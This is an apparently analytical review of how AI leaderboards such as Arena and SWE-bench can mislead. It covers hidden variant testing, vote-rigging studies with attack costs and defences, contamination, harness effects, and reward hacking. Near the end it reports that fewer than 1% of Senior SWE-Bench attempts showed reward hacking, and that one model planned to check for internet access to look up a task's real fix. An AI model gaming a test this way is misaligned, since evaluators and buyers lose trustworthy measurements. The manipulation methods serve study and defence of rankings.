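Arena complained that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises the researchers' own estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's. By either count, proprietary models received most of the data.

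Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", saying it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024. An earlier version of those rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, describes anonymous tests. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that a provider may test several variants, so the old rules evidently hadn't made this clear.

In response to claims of preferential treatment, Arena said it had run more tests for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers' counts support this, with three variants for OpenAI and one for xAI. But the comparison leaves out Meta, with 43, and Google, with 10. Cohere's private tests also began only after its researchers had learned of the practice in talks with Arena in late 2024. The rules may well have been the same for everyone, but a provider couldn't benefit from them if it didn't know it could submit ten variants.

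Arena's objection to the 112% gain is mostly right. The figure comes from ArenaHard, a fixed test judged by an AI, and nobody measured a gain among Arena's human voters. The researchers did name the test, though a hurried reader could easily miss this. ArenaHard's rankings usually match Arena's closely, so training on Arena data probably does help on Arena, but by an unknown amount.

The researchers mainly demanded that Arena publish every private score permanently. They also wanted it to limit private variants, for example to three at a time, and to retire proprietary and open models at equal rates. Arena agreed to list the models it retires and to mark some scores as provisional, but it still doesn't publish private scores. Publishing them would let readers see how many variants a provider had tried. It might also discourage providers from testing early, since rivals would learn about their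 progress.

### How much luck the best of 27 adds

Suppose a provider tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each variant meets different users and requests. A single variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring more than 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

1 − 0.975²⁷ = 50%

On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors too high. This assumes that each variant's luck is independent of the others'.

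To convert this into points, divide the half-width of a 95% interval by 1.96. An interval of ±5 therefore means a standard error of about 2.6 points. For a test with n votes against equally strong opponents, the researchers give the formula

standard error = 347.4/√n

which is 11 points for 1,000 votes.

| Variants tested | Average luck of the best | With an interval of ±5 | With 1,000 votes each |
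|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 1 point | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3 points | 13 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 5 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6 points | 25 points |

On the Text Arena list of early September 2026, 5 extra points would have tied the fifth model with the third. The 22 points from a short test are more than the gap between first and twelfth place.

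The formula ignores ties, which make scores a little less noisy. If a quarter of the votes are ties, the figures in the last column fall by about 13%. With that correction, the formula gives an interval of ±11 for Claude Fable 5.1's 2,906 votes on the September list, the same as Arena reported.

The first few variants bring much of the benefit. Even with a limit of three, a provider could expect to gain about 9 points by luck if each variant received 1,000 votes. Collecting more votes also reduces this gain, but slowly. In May 2025 LMArena normally collected 3,000 votes on a public model before listing it, and with that many votes per variant, the best of 27 would still gain about 13 points by luck.

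The researchers originally estimated the boost at about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena fairly objected that this number came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores. The revised paper gives 50 points for 20 variants, although one of its summaries still has the old figure. The original estimate implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the variants' scores, and the revised one implies about 27.

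For equally good variants, the two sides nearly agree once the researchers' figure is corrected. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, Arena estimated a boost of about 11 points. The researchers calculated 18, using an approximation that is too high unless the number of variants is enormous. The exact answer is 14 points, or about 12 if a quarter of the votes are ties.

Cohere also tried this on Arena. It submitted the same model twice under different code names, without telling Arena they were identical. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the result was ordinary noise. Arena was right that it was noise, since the gap was 17 points, give or take about 30, and identical copies tested this way would differ by 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider exploits this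 noise when it publishes only the higher of two scores.

Fresh votes remove the luck, because the provider didn't use them to choose the model. If Arena pools 1,000 private votes with 2,000 fresh ones, a 22-point head start shrinks to about 7 points, and with 9,000 fresh votes to about 2. Dropping the private votes would remove it immediately. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether it pools the private votes or drops them. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on Code Arena and three other lists using only votes from July 1 onwards, but it didn't explain why.

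### An advantage that fresh votes don't remove

In practice, a provider's variants differ in quality as well as luck. As an example, the researchers suppose that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the provider tests 27 of them with 1,000 votes each, the winner's score will be above the variants' average by about

2.0 × √(20² + 11²) = 46 points

About 11 of those points come from luck and will fade as new votes arrive. The other 35 will remain because Arena's voters actually prefer that variant.

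Nobody outside the providers knows how large the true differences between variants usually are. Cohere tested two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and they scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is 38 points, give or take about 34, so it probably wasn't all chance. Nine other models scored between the two.

Arena considers this kind of gain a benefit because a good test should help providers find their best model, but the researchers think it distorts the ranking, since a provider that tests many variants can overtake a rival that has better models but submits only one. Who is right depends on whether voters preferred the winner for its accuracy or its style, and the provider can't tell which from the score.

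In April 2025, after its private tests, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena but didn't release that version. The entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place and is the best-known case of a variant suited to Arena's voters.

In the statement Willison (2025) reprinted, Arena blamed Meta's interpretation of the site's policy. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to update its rules, and added the downloadable version to the site, where it placed 32nd.

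This gap came mostly from a real preference among voters, so more votes on the experimental version wouldn't have closed it. Style seems to have accounted for much of that preference, since the experimental version did worse when Arena adjusted for style and tone.

Arena's current rules would forbid Meta from submitting one version for ranking and releasing another. Meta could still release the customised version. Everyone would then get the model Arena had ranked, but Meta would have chosen it for its appeal to Arena's voters, and a company that wanted short, sober answers might be worse off.

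### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a provider tested, so they can't work out how much luck contributed to its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead asked how many variants a provider could have tested before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence that its model was better.

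How much a developer gains by publishing only the best variant depends on how similar the variants are. Every variant answers the same benchmark questions, and two near-copies get mostly the same ones right. A set of questions that happens to suit one therefore also suits the other, so choosing between them gains very little. Yang and Chen measure this similarity by the correlation between the variants' scores, which is 1 if chance affects their scores identically. After testing 27 variants, a convincing lead has to be as large as it would after about 19 independent attempts if the correlation is 0.42, but only as large as after about 5 if it is 0.86.

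A sensitivity curve shows how many hidden variants a lead can survive at each level of correlation. The figures below are for first place on the older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their benchmark results. They allow for uncertainty in the size of the lead and in how similar the two competing models are.

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden variants the lead can survive |
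|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more |

If every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead is convincing only if the provider tested eight or fewer. With 27 variants, the correlation would have to be at least 0.85.

Outsiders can't observe this correlation, and even measurements on similar models produce very different results. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on two benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.90 across all the individual questions but only 0.46 between the overall scores. The overall score gave both benchmarks equal weight, although one had 1,319 questions and the other had 14,042. The smaller benchmark therefore produced 91% of the chance variation in the overall score, and the versions agreed much less on its questions. When Yang and Chen also allowed for a different mix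 of subjects in the larger benchmark, the correlation rose to 0.92.

On Arena, similarity between variants does much less to limit score inflation, because each variant gets its own users and requests. Even identical copies can get different scores by chance, as Cohere found. The figure of two standard errors for the best of 27 therefore fits Arena better than it fits a benchmark.

Yang and Chen also audited the older Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions. They checked 394 claims that a model is better than the next one down in the ranking. In 391 cases the lead was too small to count as evidence, even if the provider had tested only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and a lead had to be at least 1.645 standard errors to count. If two models were equally good, chance alone would give the first a lead of 0.17 standard errors or more 43%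 of the time.

The other three claims concerned the top three places. Yang and Chen then assumed that each provider had tested 27 variants, the number found for Meta on Arena, with a correlation of at least 0.56. Under that assumption, the claims for first and third place were no longer supported. For second place, the two competing models were too similar for the method to work, but a cruder correction that is valid for any correlation still supported the claim. On the newer version of the leaderboard, the claim for fourth place was still supported after every correction in the main audit.

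The result of 391 out of 394 is less damning than it sounds, because most neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and the audit didn't test whether the tenth model was better than the hundredth. The order of most neighbours is still unreliable whether or not anyone tested hidden variants, so hidden testing matters for the few leads that would otherwise look convincing.

Yang and Chen suggest that operators ask providers how many variants they tested, or confirm the winner's score on new data. Their own method works only if the provider chose its variants before seeing any results. On Arena, a provider can study the votes on its first ten variants and train an eleventh to win more votes, and a correction based on the number of variants doesn't account for this. LMArena gives providers samples of the votes. In May 2025 it limited these samples to 20% of the votes on an unreleased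 model, but its current policy states no limit.

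## Rigged votes and rankings that turn on a few votes

If the top two models in a vote ranking are almost equal, a few honest votes can decide which comes first. People can also cast false votes to push a model up or down, which is easier when the ranking is close. Better security would not help when honest votes are nearly tied.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change a ranking's leader. Testing every pair of votes in a set of 57,477 older Chatbot Arena votes would have meant refitting the scores 1.65 billion times. Their software instead estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to check whether the ranking changes. It can miss a smaller set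 of votes that would also change the leader, but the refit confirms any change it finds.

Removing just two votes, 0.003% of the data, makes two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. One user had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. Both times GPT-4 lost to a far weaker model. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers, and both times it judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's.

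Upsets like these have the most influence because a model's score is set so that its predicted wins equal its actual wins. A loss to a model it should beat nine times in ten leaves it 0.9 wins below its predicted total, while a loss to an equal leaves it 0.5 below. Removing two of these upsets therefore removes a shortfall of 1.8 wins. For a model that wins 70% of its 2,000 votes, this raises the score by about 0.7 points, while the margin of error would be about 17 points. So two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are within about a point of each other, which is much too close to show which is better.

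Uneven pairings add to the problem. The data cover 64 models, or 2,016 possible pairs, so the average pair has fewer than 30 votes. The order of the top two depends largely on their results against other models, and they don't meet the same opponents equally often. One may lose to a weak model it rarely faces, while the other never faces that model. The study's calculation left out the extra weight Arena gives to votes on rare pairs, which could make a single upset count for even more.

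When the researchers excluded every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, they had to remove 63 votes, or about 0.1% of the data.

These are worst cases, in which somebody removes exactly the votes that matter. When the researchers removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed first in 77. The percentages also make the ranking sound more fragile than it is, because they are shares of all votes, and most of those are on other models. On the Text Arena list of early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led by 2 points with 27,189 votes. By the same arithmetic, erasing that lead would mean removing about 160 of its wins over equally strong models, which is 0.6% of its own votes and a far smaller share of Text Arena's total.

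### How other rankings compare

The same method produced very different results on other data.

| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
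| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The ranking of the best basketball teams is almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though basketball results are not a matter of taste. This suggests that rankings are fragile mainly because the top contenders are so close, rather than because voters are careless. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is steadier because experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions. That may help, but MT-Bench also compared only six models, so the top two were less likely to be nearly equal.

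*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to other changes. In the same set of 57,477 votes, reversing three changed the leader. Adding nine votes also changed it, even in a version of the test where the higher-scoring model won every added vote and the researchers chose only which models to pair. An operator's choice of pairings can therefore matter in a close race, although the higher-scoring model wouldn't win every real vote.

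The newer study's search took five removals to change the leader, compared with two for Huang, Shen and colleagues. On WebDev Arena it took 179, compared with 18 in the earlier study. The two studies may handle ties differently. Either way, the newer figures are better read as numbers of changes that are sufficient, not as the fewest possible.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. Readers who ignore leads within the margin of error are therefore much better protected, though not completely.

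Removing a whole model changed the rankings more. When the researchers deleted the most influential model in the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Text Arena keeps the votes on retired models, and this result is a good reason to do so.

### How a vote on two models can move a third

Someone who wants to promote a model can vote for it whenever it appears, but the site had about 190 models in early 2025, so each appeared in only about 1% of battles. Votes on other models can also help, because a model's score depends on how strong its opponents are.

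Suppose model T has beaten model B in 60 of 100 battles, and its rival R has beaten model C in 60 of 100. B and C have split their own 100 battles evenly, so T and R have the same score. Somebody then adds 20 false votes for B against C, which gives B 70 wins out of 120 and a lead of about 58 points over C. Because B now looks stronger than C, T also leads R by about 58 points, although nobody cast a new vote on either of them. On a real list, where every model has many opponents, each false vote has a far smaller effect.

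An attacker has to know which models wrote the answers to cast such votes, so anonymity is the main defence. Arena's filters can catch leaked names but not recognisable habits of wording. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple software could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested. The team included all three of Arena's founders, who had an interest in finding weaknesses and in showing they could fix them.

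Models are harder to recognize when the attacker doesn't choose the request. In a later study of answers from ordinary Arena battles, precision was over 80% for most of the open-weight models tested, but only 40% to 50% for proprietary ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

### What the simulated attacks achieved

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated attacks on a copy of Chatbot Arena's voting records. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100 false votes, but the attacker had to go through 206,000 battles to find enough with that model in them. Lifting a model from 129th to 125th took only 381 votes, partly because models near the bottom had fewer votes to outweigh. In *InterPol* (2026), which used different data, the attacker also voted against the target's rivals and needed 22,200 battles to raise a fifth-placed model to first.

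In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to test whether rigging votes on other models could raise a target model's rank. When the attacker knew the models' names, 20,000 rigged votes raised six target models by an average of about 10 places, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on the target. In one example, a small Microsoft model rose 15 places.

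The paper's summary says that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank, but these larger gains took tens of thousands. The six models also started at 92nd place on average, and where scores are close together, a small change in score can move a model many places. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to recognise them and other people were also voting, the two versions of the attack gained an average of 5 and 3 places.

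In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack on a public dataset of just over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. The attacks could use up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about 10% of the total, or up to 10 added models.

| Attack | What it involves | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | False votes, including votes on other models | 20 places |
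| Strategic nomination | Adding copies of other models whose presence helps the target | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Many requests of a kind the target does well | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

The 45-place gain is exceptional, since only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. Nomination alone usually raised a model by one to seven places. But false votes equal to less than 2% of the total could lift many models two or three places.

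Strategic prompting is the hardest to call cheating, because every vote can be honest. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added battles in Hungarian, a language in which it did unusually well. A similar shift can happen without manipulation if a ranking site becomes popular in Hungary. Fleisig and colleagues also found smaller side effects from nomination in the original data. The presence of one company's models could move another model by up to four places, though chance explained part of this.

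A provider can also submit copies of its model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that under Arena's scoring method this can raise the provider's chance of having the top model, even if every voter is honest. Each copy gets its own votes and so another chance of a lucky score. Unlike privately tested variants, all the copies are public. Submitting copies works best when models are closely matched, and in early 2026 Arena's top model had only a 58% win rate against the twentieth.

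### What the real site would change

All of these attacks ran on saved data, where nobody stopped a suspicious voter. The researchers avoided the live rankings for ethical reasons.

The largest difference is probably the number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Text Arena has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be at least 100,000 manipulated votes, and 10% at least 500,000. Code Arena and Search Arena have vote totals closer to the study's, so they should be easier to rig. A newly listed model is also easier to move up or down the ranking than Text Arena's total suggests, because a single vote affects a model with 3,000 votes about nine times as much as a model with 27,000.

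Arena also blocks some of this activity. By January 2025 it had bot protection, limits on each user's activity, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from software. It later added a filter for abnormal voting patterns. Its limit on repeated requests should also hinder an attacker who relies on a small set of them.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues describe the attacker's cost as

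cost = (N/m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of identifying the model

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs and m is the number that Arena allows per account. With no defences, one account would be enough, and the researchers estimate the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for identifying the model. Halving the limit per account doubles the number of accounts needed, and a CAPTCHA raises the cost of every action. But they concede that Arena can't completely stop an attacker with enough money, who could hire people to vote.

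These measures do less against nomination and prompting. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no existing protection against either. But Arena decides which models to list, so an outsider couldn't add ten copies of a model without its agreement. Separate rankings by language should also limit the damage from a flood of Hungarian requests, but only for readers who use those rankings.

### Who would gain, and whether anyone has tried

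Providers have the clearest motive to rig votes. They are also best placed to recognise their own models, because they know the training data and can keep records of what the models write. A provider could vote down a competitor's models too, though this is harder than voting up its own.

People with no connection to a provider can also profit from rigged votes. Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has taken bets on which company will have the best AI model, and it decides them by the Text Arena ranking. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June* shows about $5 million in trades by 7,380 traders on the June 2026 market. A similar market for December 31 had attracted only about $10,000 when Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* recorded it. If two models share a rank, the unrounded score decides the bet, so a trader could make money from a difference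 too small to matter to a buyer.

Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* warns that prediction markets give people a reason to inflate a model's rank with bots. Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits from the warning, but the incentive is real. The trading volume overstates that incentive, because a manipulator can win only what other people are willing to bet at a good price. The bets are also on companies rather than models. In early September the top three models on Text Arena's standard list were all Anthropic's, so reordering those three would not have changed the outcome of the bets.

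There is little evidence that anyone has tried to rig Arena's votes. In January 2025 Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking, and the studies by Min, Fleisig and Oyarhoseini and their colleagues report no real attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but a careful attacker would vote like everyone else most of the time, and Arena might not notice. Outsiders would struggle to check, because the 2025 data don't show which sessions belong to the same voter.

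### Defences and their costs

Most of the proposed defences also affect honest users. Logins make it more expensive to create many accounts, but people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous. Stopping users from viewing many battles without voting would make it harder for an attacker to wait for a particular model, but it would conflict with Arena's battles inside direct chats, which users are free to skip.

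Another idea is to discard votes that look improbable. Min and colleagues tried removing every vote in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. Their attack still raised its target model by at least 6 places on average. The filter would also remove honest upsets, which should happen in up to 30% of such battles, so it would exaggerate the favourites' strength. Arena shouldn't simply delete the two surprising votes against GPT-4 either, because they may be honest.

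Checking each user's whole voting record is fairer than judging single votes. In tests by Huang, Nasr and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, this caught crude attackers but missed those whose votes mostly followed the public ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that attackers who copy them can be detected. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

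Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. In their test, this reduced the largest gain from nomination, from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of requests of one kind can't dominate. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a group, and equal weights could give a rare kind of request too much influence.

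The proposal by Hays and colleagues is the neatest of these, though it deals only with copies of a provider's own models. Each provider has to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a provider submits two identical models and ranks X above Y. If X scores 1500 and Y happens to score 1510, both get 1500. If X scores 1510 and Y scores 1500, the scores stand. Either way, the provider's best score is the one X earned, so adding Y gained it almost nothing. (Y's battles can still shift the other scores a little.)

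A provider that honestly misjudges its own models could lose points under this rule, but in the researchers' simulations the ranking became more accurate overall even when providers made some mistakes. The rule can't detect false votes or separate two rivals that are equally good. For such rivals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that operators collect more votes on the pairs that matter, or delay an update when a few votes would change the result.

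## Faults that task benchmarks and vote rankings share

A ranking can mislead even when nobody has tried to rig it. Comparing a vote ranking with a benchmark helps reveal this only if the two methods go wrong in different ways. Most faults of benchmarks have a counterpart in vote rankings, and some faults affect both.

### Training towards the test

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems reported in real open-source Python projects, and it checks each fix by running the project's own tests. AI developers came to quote their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems checked by human reviewers, whenever they released a model. But the projects and the fixes their programmers eventually wrote are public, so a model may have been trained on both.

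In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test, after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) recount this in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that general AI is impossible, so they are hardly neutral about benchmarks, but OpenAI was casting doubt on its own past scores as well as its competitors'.

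Contamination often shows up as a drop in scores when the questions change. SWE-bench Pro uses code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and it's impossible to tell how much from the two scores alone.

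To check whether a model has already seen a multiple-choice test, researchers can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to guess it. Some commercial models guessed correctly, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. But Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable in all circumstances. Contamination is easier to prevent than to prove, and test makers can prevent it by keeping the questions private or by writing new ones after the models' training ends.

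A model can learn what Arena's voters tend to ask and which answers they choose, even though it can't memorise the answers because voters mostly bring new requests. Arena (2026) demonstrated this in October by training image models on 5 million of its own votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. FLUX.2-dev rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image list, and Ideogram 4 overtook every open-source model listed there.

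The pictures may well be better, but the new ranks could also reflect a closer match to the taste of one site's users, because votes from that site trained the models and its users then judged the pictures. Votes from a different audience would help separate the two explanations. Giving all providers equal access to voting data would also help, but only by making the advantage fairer.

### Saturation and bunching

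Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led SWE-bench Verified with 95.0%, and that 99 of the 100 scores on the list were self-reported. A score of 95.0% left only 25 problems on which a better model could improve. Vals AI dropped the test from its index in August.

The usual remedy for saturation is a harder test. Terminal-Bench shows how much a nearly saturated test can understate the gap between models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9%, both in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, in the same harness, they scored 33.8% and 21.1%, so the gap grew from about 4 points to almost 13. The first release of version 3.0 had only 74 tasks, which makes its scores less precise, but it clearly left more room for higher scores.

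Arena scores have no maximum, so a vote ranking can't saturate in quite this way, but the leading models do bunch together. On the Text Arena list of early September 2026, the leader would win only about 53% of battles against the twelfth model. If someone asks for a polite email, both will probably write a good one.

Repeating a test can't separate two models that always score 100% on it. More votes can eventually separate two models with close scores in a vote ranking, but the difference may be too small to matter. Harder questions help in vote rankings as well as in benchmarks. In December 2025, Arena recommended its Expert ranking, which covers expert-level requests, for telling the leading models apart. Such a ranking shows larger differences between models, but its confidence intervals are wider because it has fewer votes.

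### Wrong answer keys and mistaken voters

Besides contamination, OpenAI reported faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected fixes that worked. Because OpenAI chose problems the model struggled with, the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, but those 82 alone are 16% of its 500 problems.

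This makes the very high scores look odd. If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, a model that hadn't memorized the expected answers could score at most 83.6%. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it passed at least 57 of them. Some of the flawed problems may still be solvable, for example if the model correctly guesses what a vague description means. Otherwise, the model had probably memorized the official fix. Near the top of a flawed and public benchmark, a higher score may therefore reflect memorization or lucky guesses more than skill.

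A task that every model fails may also be faulty. Such tasks often turned out to be broken during the making of Harbor-Index, a set of difficult tasks for agents published by Terminal-Bench. The instructions may conflict with the program that checks the result, or a file that the model needs may be missing. Most of the work on the set went into separating broken tasks from hard ones.

Time limits can produce wrong marks too. Arjmandi (2026) ran coding models on private tasks for *Harness or Model?* and checked 81 runs that had hit the time limit. In 22, the model had already produced a fix that passed the tests. Counting every unfinished run as a failure measures speed as well as skill, which may suit some buyers but should be a deliberate choice.

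Voters don't need an answer key, but they can still prefer a wrong answer. Random mistakes have a limited effect. Suppose a model would win 64% of its battles against a rival if voters made no mistakes, which is a lead of 100 points. If one voter in ten mistakenly picks the worse answer, the model will win 61.2% and its lead will shrink to 79 points, but it will still rank above the rival.

Mistakes that voters share are worse than random ones, because they don't cancel out. If nearly everyone misses the same kind of invented fact, a model that invents such facts keeps its advantage however many people vote. Errors in a benchmark's answer key have the same effect, since they recur in every run. They also lower the scores of the best models most, because those models are the most likely to give the correct answer that the key rejects. Benchmark operators can reduce the problem by having experts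 review the tasks that strong models fail, and Arena's factuality ranking addresses some of the errors that voters miss.

### Harness and settings

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the run. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The 100% score shows what the model can do with suitable software around it, but only the 70.3% score is comparable with other models' scores on the standard setup.

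Studies that swap one general-purpose coding harness for another usually find a much smaller effect than this gap of almost 30 points. *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Pi, an open-source alternative. The team was from Berkeley and Arena, and included two of Arena's founders. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 60 tasks three times: 30 from SWE-bench Lite, a set of simpler bug fixes, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

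Success rates barely changed with the harness. In *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (2026), the venture capitalist Tunguz tested all 42 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. One was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or so expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But Tunguz notes that the study could detect only differences of about 15 points or more. It would probably have missed a harness that added 8 points, which is slightly more than the gap between first and thirteenth place on the Vals Index.

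Costs differed much more, by up to five times for the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi. Fable 5 passed about 97% of its attempts in all three harnesses but cost twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi (Fuentes Leone, 2026, *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness*). A buyer who takes a cost figure from a ranking should check which harness produced it.

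Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran some of the same setups twice as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median case, and rerunning the same setup altered the same share, as Dickson (2026) reports in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*. Where the data were good enough to put an upper limit on a harness's effect, that limit was 2 to 5 points. Exceptions included the OpenCode harness, which was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead with another.

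An average can also hide opposite effects. Arjmandi tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own harness and in a neutral one, and it scored 48.8% and 50.0% overall. In Anthropic's harness, it scored 9 points lower on tasks from software projects but almost 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. The test included only 19 contest problems, and Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results, so the test needs to be repeated before anyone relies on this finding.

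Other studies find that the harness has a large effect. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a harness that shortens old tool results as the model's working memory fills up and steps in when the model gets stuck. With very little memory available, this harness raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. *How good is your harness?* found that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model. The most likely explanation for the differing findings is that well-made harnesses perform alike when a model has enough memory and the right tools, but the choice of harness matters a lot when one is poorly made or when a good one can work around a tight limit.

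Even a modest effect can change the order of a close ranking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. In the benchmark's own harness, Fable 5 led by 80.4% to 78.2%. The margins of error are about 2 points, so neither order is certain. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 was 88.0%, almost 10 points above the model's score in the benchmark's harness.

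Vote rankings have the same fault, because voters judge a model only as Arena runs it. Arena chooses the effort level and, in Code Arena and Agent Arena, supplies the tools. The old WebDev Arena required a file format that lowered some models' scores by up to 89 points, and voters had no way of knowing this.

Safeguards can change which model does the work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The handover appeared only in a separate log. The evaluators sensibly reported separate results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone and those Opus helped with. A voter comparing two answers can't tell whether a second model helped with one of them.

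Evaluators can reduce the harness problem by running every model repeatedly in both a common harness and its provider's own, and publishing all the results. This is expensive, and buyers who use a different harness will still need to run their own trial.

### Cheating and recognising a test

Some models pass tests in ways their makers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, lets models use the internet to test skills such as setting up a working environment. In its first results, fewer than 1% of attempts showed signs of reward hacking. At that rate, cheating could raise a score by less than one point.

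Fable 5 attempted a task taken from Immich, an open-source photo manager. It wrote that the task looked like a change already made in the original project, and that it would check whether it had internet access to look at the real solution. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (July 2026) announced tighter restrictions in response.

Evaluators measure cheating on a test separately from recognising one. They can search the record of a run for forbidden actions, such as opening the original fix, and they can count the runs in which a model writes that it seems to be taking a test. Both counts are minimums, because a model can recall a fix without looking it up or recognise a test without mentioning it.

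Cutting off internet access stops models from looking up the answers, the most obvious way to cheat. Pan and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Lite, and Liu and Han also ran their coding tasks offline, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026). However, this makes the test less like ordinary programming, where looking things up is part of the job, and models can still use memorised answers.

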